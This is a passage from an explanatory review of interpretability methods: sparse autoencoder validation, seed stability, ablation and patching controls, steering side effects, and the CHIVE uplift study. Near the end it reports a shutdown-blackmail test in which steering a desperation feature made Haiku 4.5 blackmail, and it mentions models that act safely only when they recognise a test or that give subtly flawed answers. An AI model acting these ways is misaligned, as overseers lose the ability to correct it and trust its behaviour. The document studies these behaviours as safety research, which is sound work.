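When all the true features were equally common, three types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent.

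Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent of features make up nearly 60 per cent of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well without finding the rest. This is a concern for anyone looking for a concept that rarely appears in ordinary text, which may be true of deception.

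The failure depends on the set-up. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *Beyond SAEs*, using 768 dimensions and equally common features. With 3,072 true features, the features a TopK SAE learned had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. With 12,288, the average fell to 0.18. They suggest that such differences may explain why earlier studies with artificial data disagreed. Nobody knows which setting best resembles a real language model.

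Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three weakened versions on real activations from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The *frozen decoder* has fixed random directions dᵢ, so it can learn only when to use them. The *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The *frozen encoder* has fixed random weights for detecting each feature, and only its thresholds and directions can change.

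The best crippled version scored 0.87 for interpretability, measured by how well labels predicted firing, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. In probing, which picks the one feature that best separates two classes of text and measures its accuracy, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. In causal editing, which tries to change one fact about a subject and leave others alone, they were 0.73 and 0.72. These figures take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were:

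| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result is partly due to the number of features compared. This dictionary had 73,728, and in a set that large some will separate positive from negative reviews by chance.

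The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. In 30 comparisons across layers and models, each with three training runs per SAE, the trained version was significantly better in 21 for probing and 20 for editing, and it always explained more variance. Each baseline also leaves part of the SAE free to learn. A soft-frozen direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a direction favoured by training, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers that maximum to about 0.3, and scores fell only moderately, to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing. On these measures, learned directions are therefore only slightly better than nearly random ones.

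One defence of SAEs is that their features may carry meaning in groups, which would make tests of single features unfair. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer features one at a time, so the defence would undermine the method's main use. They also tested probes that use five features together, and the best baselines trailed trained SAEs by only 3 to 8 per cent. Even so, they describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs.

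These comparisons don't show whether a particular feature is genuine, because the interpretability scores are averages over 100 or 200 randomly chosen features. A trained SAE could contain a deception feature that no baseline reproduces, and the average would barely change. But a label score of 0.9 is no longer evidence that the model learned the concept. To support the claim that it did, a researcher can find the highest-scoring deception feature in the baselines, using the same texts, and report its score beside the original.

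### Whether the same feature comes back

Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a feature belongs to the model, it should reappear when researchers change the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with different seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 features. They paired the features one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once for the directions and once for the detecting weights. They called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

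The SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

A feature can have a good label and still not reappear when an SAE is trained with a different seed. One feature had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.87 in detection. The feature matched with it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. Features found with more seeds had better labels on average, but many found with only one seed also scored well.

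Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on a middle layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of them, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The type of SAE made a large difference:

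| SAE type | Average active features | Stable | Unstable | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 72% | 3% | 0.88 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3% | 0.88 |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 10% | 0.89 |

The ReLU type, whose training formula was given earlier, is the most stable but reproduces the activations least accurately. More training does not remove the instability in TopK, where about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

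Removing the stable features from the SAE's reconstruction also harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features fire less often. The unstable features' labels mostly described surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

Stability across runs distinguished trained networks from untrained ones, but label scores did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although labels could still score highly in detection. A researcher who reports that a feature reappeared in 90 of 95 runs therefore gives readers information they couldn't get from its label score.

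In artificial data, Choi and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.90 between how well two runs with different seeds agreed on their directions and how well they recovered the true ones. They caution that agreement does not by itself establish recovery. All runs share the same training objective, and if that objective favours a distorted answer, every run can reach it. Feature absorption, in which, for example, a "maths" feature fails to activate on algebra, could recur in every run for this reason.

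Changing the dictionary size or the training data is a harder test than changing the seed, and the outcome is harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues replaced the SAE's quick estimate of feature strengths with a separate calculation for each input. On the image model CLIP, their method found one golden retriever feature with a small dictionary and six related features with a dictionary four times as large, including ones for fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Ordinary ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same single feature at both sizes. Neither result is obviously wrong, because the model may contain the finer features along with the broad one. Changing the training data can remove a feature. For example, SAEs trained on chat conversations found a refusal feature that SAEs trained on web text generally did not.

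Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same feature. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends checking whether two matched features have the same effect on the model's output when removed, as well as whether they point in similar directions. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports a mean similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features from different seeds. But its measure of how localised the causal effects are stayed stable when the physics networks themselves were retrained.

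### Why several explanations can fit

One possible cause of disagreement between seeds, and the one Paulo and Belrose give, is that the training objective has many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. Better training can help with this. Choi and colleagues' method raised the average similarity of matched directions to 0.84, which is 17.6 per cent above the average of six types of SAE but only 1.9 per cent above the best of them. They tested only small models.

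Another cause of instability would remain even with perfect training. If a model stores several related concepts in a plane, two arrows at right angles can describe every point in it, but so can the same pair rotated, and an SAE may learn either pair. Gerasimov and colleagues built such a case with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, while the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same region of the activation space. The paper does not claim that this accounts for every unstable feature. Where it does, a researcher can defend the claim that the model represents something in this region, but not that one direction in it stands for one concept.

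In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values give different distributions of data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to explanations of neural networks. They chose a network small enough to list every candidate explanation. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" or "A without B, or B without A".

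They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right output on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logical steps that fit the activations, and found 536 on average. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with one another.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could carry out their steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions did not narrow these down, because a match counted as perfect only if changing the neurons always had the effect that the algorithm predicted.

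As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training the network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to four tasks. These are toy networks, and large language models may be more constrained, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

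Whether this matters depends on the claim. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different quantities but make identical predictions, and they lose nothing by keeping both. If an explanation only has to predict or control the network on the kinds of input tested, any of the 159 matches will do. But a researcher who claims that the network computes XOR by one of the two algorithms needs evidence against the other, which none of the tests in this experiment provides.

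## Changing the feature to see what it does

Most of the tests described so far don't change the model's computation. They can show that a label fits a feature and that training produced the feature, but the feature may still have no effect on what the model writes. To find out, researchers change the feature while the model is running and compare the output with that of an ordinary run.

### Ablation, steering and patching

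Ablation takes away what a feature contributes. For an SAE feature with strength fᵢ(x) and direction dᵢ, Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the operation do(fᵢ := 0), which turns the activation vector x into

x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

and leaves the rest of the vector as it was. For a neuron, zero may be a value that it rarely takes. Mean ablation therefore sets the neuron to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation gives it the value it has on some other prompt.

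Steering can add αr to the activations, as described earlier, or multiply a neuron's activation v(x) by a chosen factor α, written do(v := αv(x)). A factor of 0 ablates the neuron, 1 changes nothing, 2 doubles the activation, and a negative factor reverses its sign.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a search for the part of a model that recalls where landmarks are:

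1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but put the saved activation in place of the component's own.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If it does, the component probably matters for the task. Researchers can also patch a single direction v of length one. If a is the activation from the Eiffel Tower run and b the one from the Colosseum run, the patched activation is

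b + (v · a − v · b)v

This vector has the Eiffel Tower's value along v and is otherwise the same as b.

### Necessity, sufficiency, dose and specificity

Ablating a feature tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour. Adding the feature where it is absent tests whether it is sufficient to produce that behaviour.

Arora and colleagues measured both for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, on a task where the model has to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They recorded m, the logit of the right form minus the logit of the wrong one. (A logit is the score from which a model computes a token's probability.) They then kept a group of neurons intact, mean-ablated all the others, and calculated

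score = (m with only the group intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

A score of 1 means the group is sufficient. The necessity test ablated the group and kept the other neurons, and a score of 0 on this test means the model cannot do the task without the group. A group of about 200 neurons came close to passing both tests.

A dose series repeats the intervention at several strengths. Arora and colleagues did this with one neuron that seemed to help the model name state capitals. They used 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and multiplied the neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. Changing this neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. A gradual response over many doses is better evidence than one successful setting,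 which a researcher may have chosen because it worked.

Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes the behaviour named in the claim and leaves others alone. Testing it requires controls.

### A worked example with controls

Suppose a researcher has a feature labelled "deception" and a set of prompts on which the model answers deceptively 60 per cent of the time. All the numbers here are invented.

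| | Deceptive answers | Sums answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60% | 90% |
| Feature ablated | 15% | 89% |
| Random direction, edit of equal size | 50% | 89% |

Ablating the feature lowers deception by 45 percentage points. But a random edit of the same size lowers it by 10 points, so some of the drop comes from disturbing the model at all. The researcher may credit the feature with the difference:

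(60 − 15) − (60 − 50) = 35 points

The sums show that ablation did not simply damage the model, but they are an easy control because arithmetic has little to do with deception. Writing fiction or keeping a secret on request would be a harder test, since a feature for "saying things that are not true" would affect those tasks too.

Ablating a direction removes only the part of the activation that lies along it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the part along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, so ablating it changes very little and makes the real feature look impressive by comparison. To make the edits equal in size, the researcher should instead subtract a random vector as long as the part that the real ablation removed, and repeat this with many random vectors. The margin of error on the 35 points depends on the number of prompts, and would be about 9 points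 with 200 prompts in each condition.

A random direction is also a weak control, because it has no connection to the prompts. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) used a stricter one. The study gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 points. Eftekharizadeh then looked for directions that encoded which option the sentence had named, and erased them while the model explained its answer.

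In Llama 3.2 3B, the directions captured the named option very accurately (R² of 0.95), and erasing them affected the explanation more than erasing random directions with similar geometry. The effect was tiny, at 0.28 per cent of what changing the expert's choice would do. The random control alone would have supported the claim, but directions fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, with edits of about the same size. Scrambling also altered other properties of the fitted directions, so these percentages do not measure exactly how much the label contributed.

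For the invented feature, the researcher could shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among the texts, pick the feature that best fits the shuffled labels, and ablate it. If this ablation cut deception to 30 per cent, it would account for 30 of the 45 points, and only the other 15 could be credited to the distinction between deceptive and honest text.

Patching needs a similar control, because inserting activations from any other run can disturb the output. When Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which a model answered into the run in which it explained, the measured output moved by 0.194. Activations from a run where the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on what the expert had said.

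### How a real cause can look unimportant

If ablation changes nothing, the feature may be irrelevant, or something else may have made up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of compensation using 1,209 factual prompts and a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's answer when everything else is held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

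For most layers and prompts, ablation did less damage than the layer's direct effect suggests, although it should do at least as much because later layers also lose an input. After the researchers ablated one attention layer (which moves information between tokens), a later attention layer contributed more to the original answer. They named this after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads. Some late layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss, so a layer that directly added 10 to a logit would seem, when ablated, to add only about 3.

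In a two-part toy model from the same paper, a backup fully compensates for the loss of the main part. The output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The backup f is 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise. In an ordinary run, the whole output comes from x. If a researcher sets x to 0, f becomes u and the output does not change, so x appears to do nothing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that real models contain no such switch. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons on a scale λ, where +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of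 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of these, meaning the unit works against the main neurons. Many of these units already opposed the correct verdict in the untouched model, and their opposition weakened when the researchers weakened the main signal. What looks like repair is then a reduction in existing opposition. The fitted lines also predicted the results at intermediate doses that the researchers had left out of the fit, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The evidence covers one task, apart from a smaller check on GPT-2, so it does not rule out true backups elsewhere.

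The same scale shows why the choice of ablation matters. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart (invented numbers), so a value of 4 carries no information about truth. Setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement pushes it past its false value of 2, to λ = −2. Setting it to 0 on the false statement moves it further from its true value of 6, to λ = +2, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to delete. Mean and resample ablation also produce a different λ for each prompt, which the researcher has not chosen.

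A small effect from a single ablation is poor evidence that a feature does not matter. Researchers can also measure the feature's direct effect, test the intervention at several strengths, or ablate the feature together with its suspected backups.

### How a patch can create its own effect

Patching can make a direction look important even when the model doesn't use it. Patching a direction changes the output only if the value along that direction differs between the two runs and the direction can affect later layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that these two properties can come from unrelated directions. A disconnected direction has different values in the two runs but doesn't affect later layers. A dormant direction could affect the output but has the same value in both runs. Patching either one alone doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum does, because the difference in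 the disconnected direction changes the value along the dormant one.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The input reaches the output only through h₃, because h₁ affects nothing and h₂ is always 0. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Judging by the output alone, the researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input.

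Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John together and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". They searched two places for a direction that encodes which name comes first. One was the MLP in layer 8, a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The other was the residual stream after that layer, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the preference reversed on average.

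| Patch | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the preference, although patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened it. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which by definition cannot influence the output, eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

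Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the method that found these directions, defend it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the check also rejects good directions. In the toy network, h₃ is the correct direction, but the check counts most of it as disconnected because a mix of h₂ and h₃ leaves the output unchanged. When they patched only the remaining part, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

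That result depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues instead describe patching along the whole line that this part lies on. In the toy network, this gives an output of 5 for both h₃ and the illusory direction. The toy network has only one output number, so it is too simple to show whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on the real model. They point out that the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find any structure rather than an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so a shift of half the preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also object to a further experiment on factual recall, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and did not test it on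 others. More broadly, they think a dormant route is a real property of the network and worth discovering.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) returns to the dispute by comparing learned directions with patches of the whole activation at the same place. It points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues accepted also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, so a larger effect is not enough to expose an illusion. Limiting the size of edits would not help either, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs. The disagreement matters less to an engineer who only wants to change the output, since a dormant route may do that. But the claim that GPT-2 normally uses this MLP to track the order of names conflicts with the result of patching the whole MLP.

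### Side effects of strong steering

Steering adds the same vector regardless of context, and adding a large amount can affect concepts outside the feature's label. Suppose the steering direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with a direction for formal language. Adding 5 units of it also adds 0.5 units of formality, which may not matter, but adding 50 units adds 5, which may be more than the model ever produces by itself. Later layers then receive activations unlike those in training. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, the response was linear only within the natural range of activations and levelled off at higher strengths, so strong steering is a poor guide to what the feature does at ordinary strength.

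Strong steering along the refusal directions described earlier also made the model refuse almost all harmless prompts. An experiment that counted only refusals of harmful requests would have missed this effect.

The effects can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which steering sometimes pushed the output in the opposite direction to the one intended. Some concepts hardly respond to steering. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering towards a particular continent raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while steering on concepts related to parity typically changed it by less than 0.01. One reason given is that a model can hold a concept in a form that no single direction captures.

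*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measured the effects of steering 300 features in each of four models and proposed screening features for likely side effects before steering them. The most useful predictor differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another.

### Features that fire without driving the behaviour

A feature can respond to a concept in the input without making the model express it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) uses two scores to separate these roles. The input score measures how well the tokens a feature promotes match the text on which it fires, and the output score measures how well those tokens match the way steering the feature changes the model's writing. In the Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores steered much better. A high input score helped little, even when the feature looked relevant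 to the concept.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report preliminary results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* on two features that both seemed to mean "green". They fired on similar text, promoted similar words and were both active when a model read a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

The two features had different effects because they connected to different later features. The researchers ranked these later features by the strength of the connection, weighted by how often the two connected features are active together. The feature that changed the answer connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The ineffective feature connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in web pages. The researchers therefore asked for the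 hex value of green, and suppressing the previously ineffective feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature could change the model's answer to a given prompt. The language model Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The error was (rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1), which is 0 when the right feature is ranked first and averages 0.5 for guessing.

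| Information given about each feature | Average error |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it fires most strongly | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the usual examples, the ranking was barely better than chance. Adding downstream features improved it, but most of the error remained. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate.

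The same researchers applied the method to features related to desperation, using a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. The model, Haiku 4.5, usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that made the model blackmail the person when strengthened. An alarm attached to one of the other features could go off whenever a conversation mentions desperation.

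### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng predict a feature's effect without running the model on any text. They treat an SAE feature as a pair of vectors. Its reading weights determine when it fires, and its direction dᵢ is what it writes into the activations. Multiplying these by the model's own weights gives two scores for every token t in the vocabulary:

input score = (reading weights) · (vector for t at the model's input)

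output score = (dᵢ after normalisation) · (vector for t at the model's output)

A high input score means the token tends to switch the feature on, and a high output score means the feature makes the model more likely to write the token. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if a few of its top tokens dominate and its top tokens are similar in both spelling and meaning.

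About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified on their output scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share that qualified on output scores rose from almost zero in the early layers to more than half in the last layer, while the share that qualified on input scores was high in the early layers and then fell quickly. Looking only at features' outputs would therefore miss early features that recognise tokens.

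To test the predictions, they ablated up to 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers and measured the change in the logit of the token each feature was supposed to promote most. The median change per layer was between 0.8 and 7.1. For non-semantic features active at the same position in the same text, it was at most 0.13. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs.

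Liu and Deng's results support the prediction that the semantic features promote the expected tokens, but they probably exaggerate the contrast with other features. The control directions had the same length, but Liu and Deng did not match how strongly the features were active, and they tested each semantic feature at its peak. The size of an ablation is the feature's activation multiplied by the length of its direction, so the control edits were probably smaller. Liu and Deng also measured the token that the semantic feature was expected to promote, and there was no particular reason to expect the control to affect that token.

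Other features influence where the next layer attends rather than promoting a clear set of words. Some of these could also be identified from the weights. Ablating features identified this way as determining what a token attends to changed its attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating controls, depending on the layer and model. A label based on example texts would not describe this role. The token scores work better for concepts with a characteristic vocabulary, such as coldness, than for deception, which can use any words.

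### Why successful steering does not prove the label

Different directions can have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tests on five traits in two models could not distinguish the effects of the original vectors from those of vectors altered at right angles to them or extracted by other methods. The eleven refusal directions discussed earlier also had similar effects when used for steering. If several directions produce the same result, the result cannot show which of them the model uses for the concept.

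Even when only one direction produces a behaviour, several labels may fit that direction. The feature that made Haiku 4.5 blackmail someone may represent acting on desperation, as its connections suggest. But the model normally refuses because it recognises the test, so a feature that weakened this suspicion, or one that made the model play along with the story, could also produce blackmail. Steering the feature in situations where these explanations predict different behaviour can help separate them. If the feature represents desperation, steering it should also change how the model acts under pressure when nothing suggests a test, but have little effect on how readily the model spots a test in a scenario where nobody is desperate.

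## Testing whether the finding improves predictions of what the model does

A finding can pass all the earlier tests and still be of little use, because someone who simply reads the model's output may already know as much. Researchers therefore also measure uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with an interpretability tool than without it:

uplift = score with the tool − score without it

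The task may be to predict what the model will do, diagnose why it did something, or change its behaviour. How much a tool helps depends heavily on what the person without it has to work with. If a tool shows that a model is processing Korean text, this tells a lot to someone who hasn't seen the conversation but nothing to someone who has. A fair comparison gives the people with and without the tool the evidence they would have in practice.

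### The CHIVE study

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, measured uplift on behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. Their standard is counterfactual simulatability: a good explanation of a behaviour should help an observer predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. To get test questions with known answers, they built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

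1. The model under study answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour.
3. An agent runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model counts how often the behaviour now occurs.
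4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". The call randomNum(10, 2) can therefore return any whole number from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The input names apparently misled the model. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, and with "upper" and "lower" it appeared 57 per cent of the time. Removing the rest of the script made almost no difference.

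Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test question states that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The statement counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. They dropped cases in between, along with vague, confounded or unrepeatable ones, which left 1,294 statements about Gemma.

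A second AI agent, the predictor, reads the transcript and the statement, then estimates the probability that the statement is true. One version of the predictor has only the transcript. The others can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. With the SAE, each call returns the 15 most active features and their labels at up to 32 tokens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in free text.

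The score, known as AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for Gemma with three different models as the predictor:

| Evidence available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
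| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. With Opus 4.8, changing the number of calls or tokens gave uplifts between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. They found no uplift for Qwen3-8B either, whether or not it reasoned in writing before answering. The tools may have a very small benefit, but they clearly added little to a careful reading of the transcript.

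### Why the tools did not help

The predictors took the tools into account. With Opus 4.8, each tool reversed the answer on roughly 8 to 16 per cent of statements, but introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

In one case where the NLA helped, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. The NLA's descriptions pointed to a memorised phrase rather than to anything in the surrounding code. The predictor raised its probability that the mistake would persist without the surrounding code from 0.25 to 0.72, and the mistake did persist. In another case, the NLA misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as a default value for an unrelated tool. The NLA described the model as listing famous streamers, and xqc is one,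 so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

Each true statement links something in the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' output usually included both, but so did the transcript, and the output almost never included the link. The NLA's output contained an explicit claim that one caused the other for only three of 479 true statements. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47 per cent of true statements and 30 per cent of false ones, so they contained some information, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved the AUROC by only 0.001.

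This result fits the distinction between association and intervention. An SAE label describes what is present at a token, but prediction requires knowing what would happen if the prompt changed. The study excluded steering and patching because a predictor that can alter the model could more or less run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. The result therefore applies only to tools that read features, and tools that intervene on them might do better.

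Uplift also depends on who reads the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to explain their own behaviour in words, and gave the explanations to five other models. The weakest readers became more accurate, but the strongest became less accurate because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Training the models to answer yes-or-no questions about prompt edits worked better, and they then did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found no sign that a model trained this way uses information about its own workings that other models lack, since the other model, trained on the same data, predicted its behaviour equally well. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used the pipeline to produce training data from a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.

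### Where behaviour cannot settle the question

Samuel Marks, who supervised the CHIVE study, calls it a fair test and says the result made him think less of the tools. But in a comment published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a summary of the study, he argues that the study does not test the strongest case for interpretability. Editing the prompt always reveals the answer in CHIVE, but interpretability should matter most where no such experiment is practical.

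One of Marks's examples is a model that avoids doing serious harm only because it recognises, without saying so, that it is in a safety test. Researchers could in principle make the test more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model has the chance to kill someone. The other example is a model that knowingly gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice.

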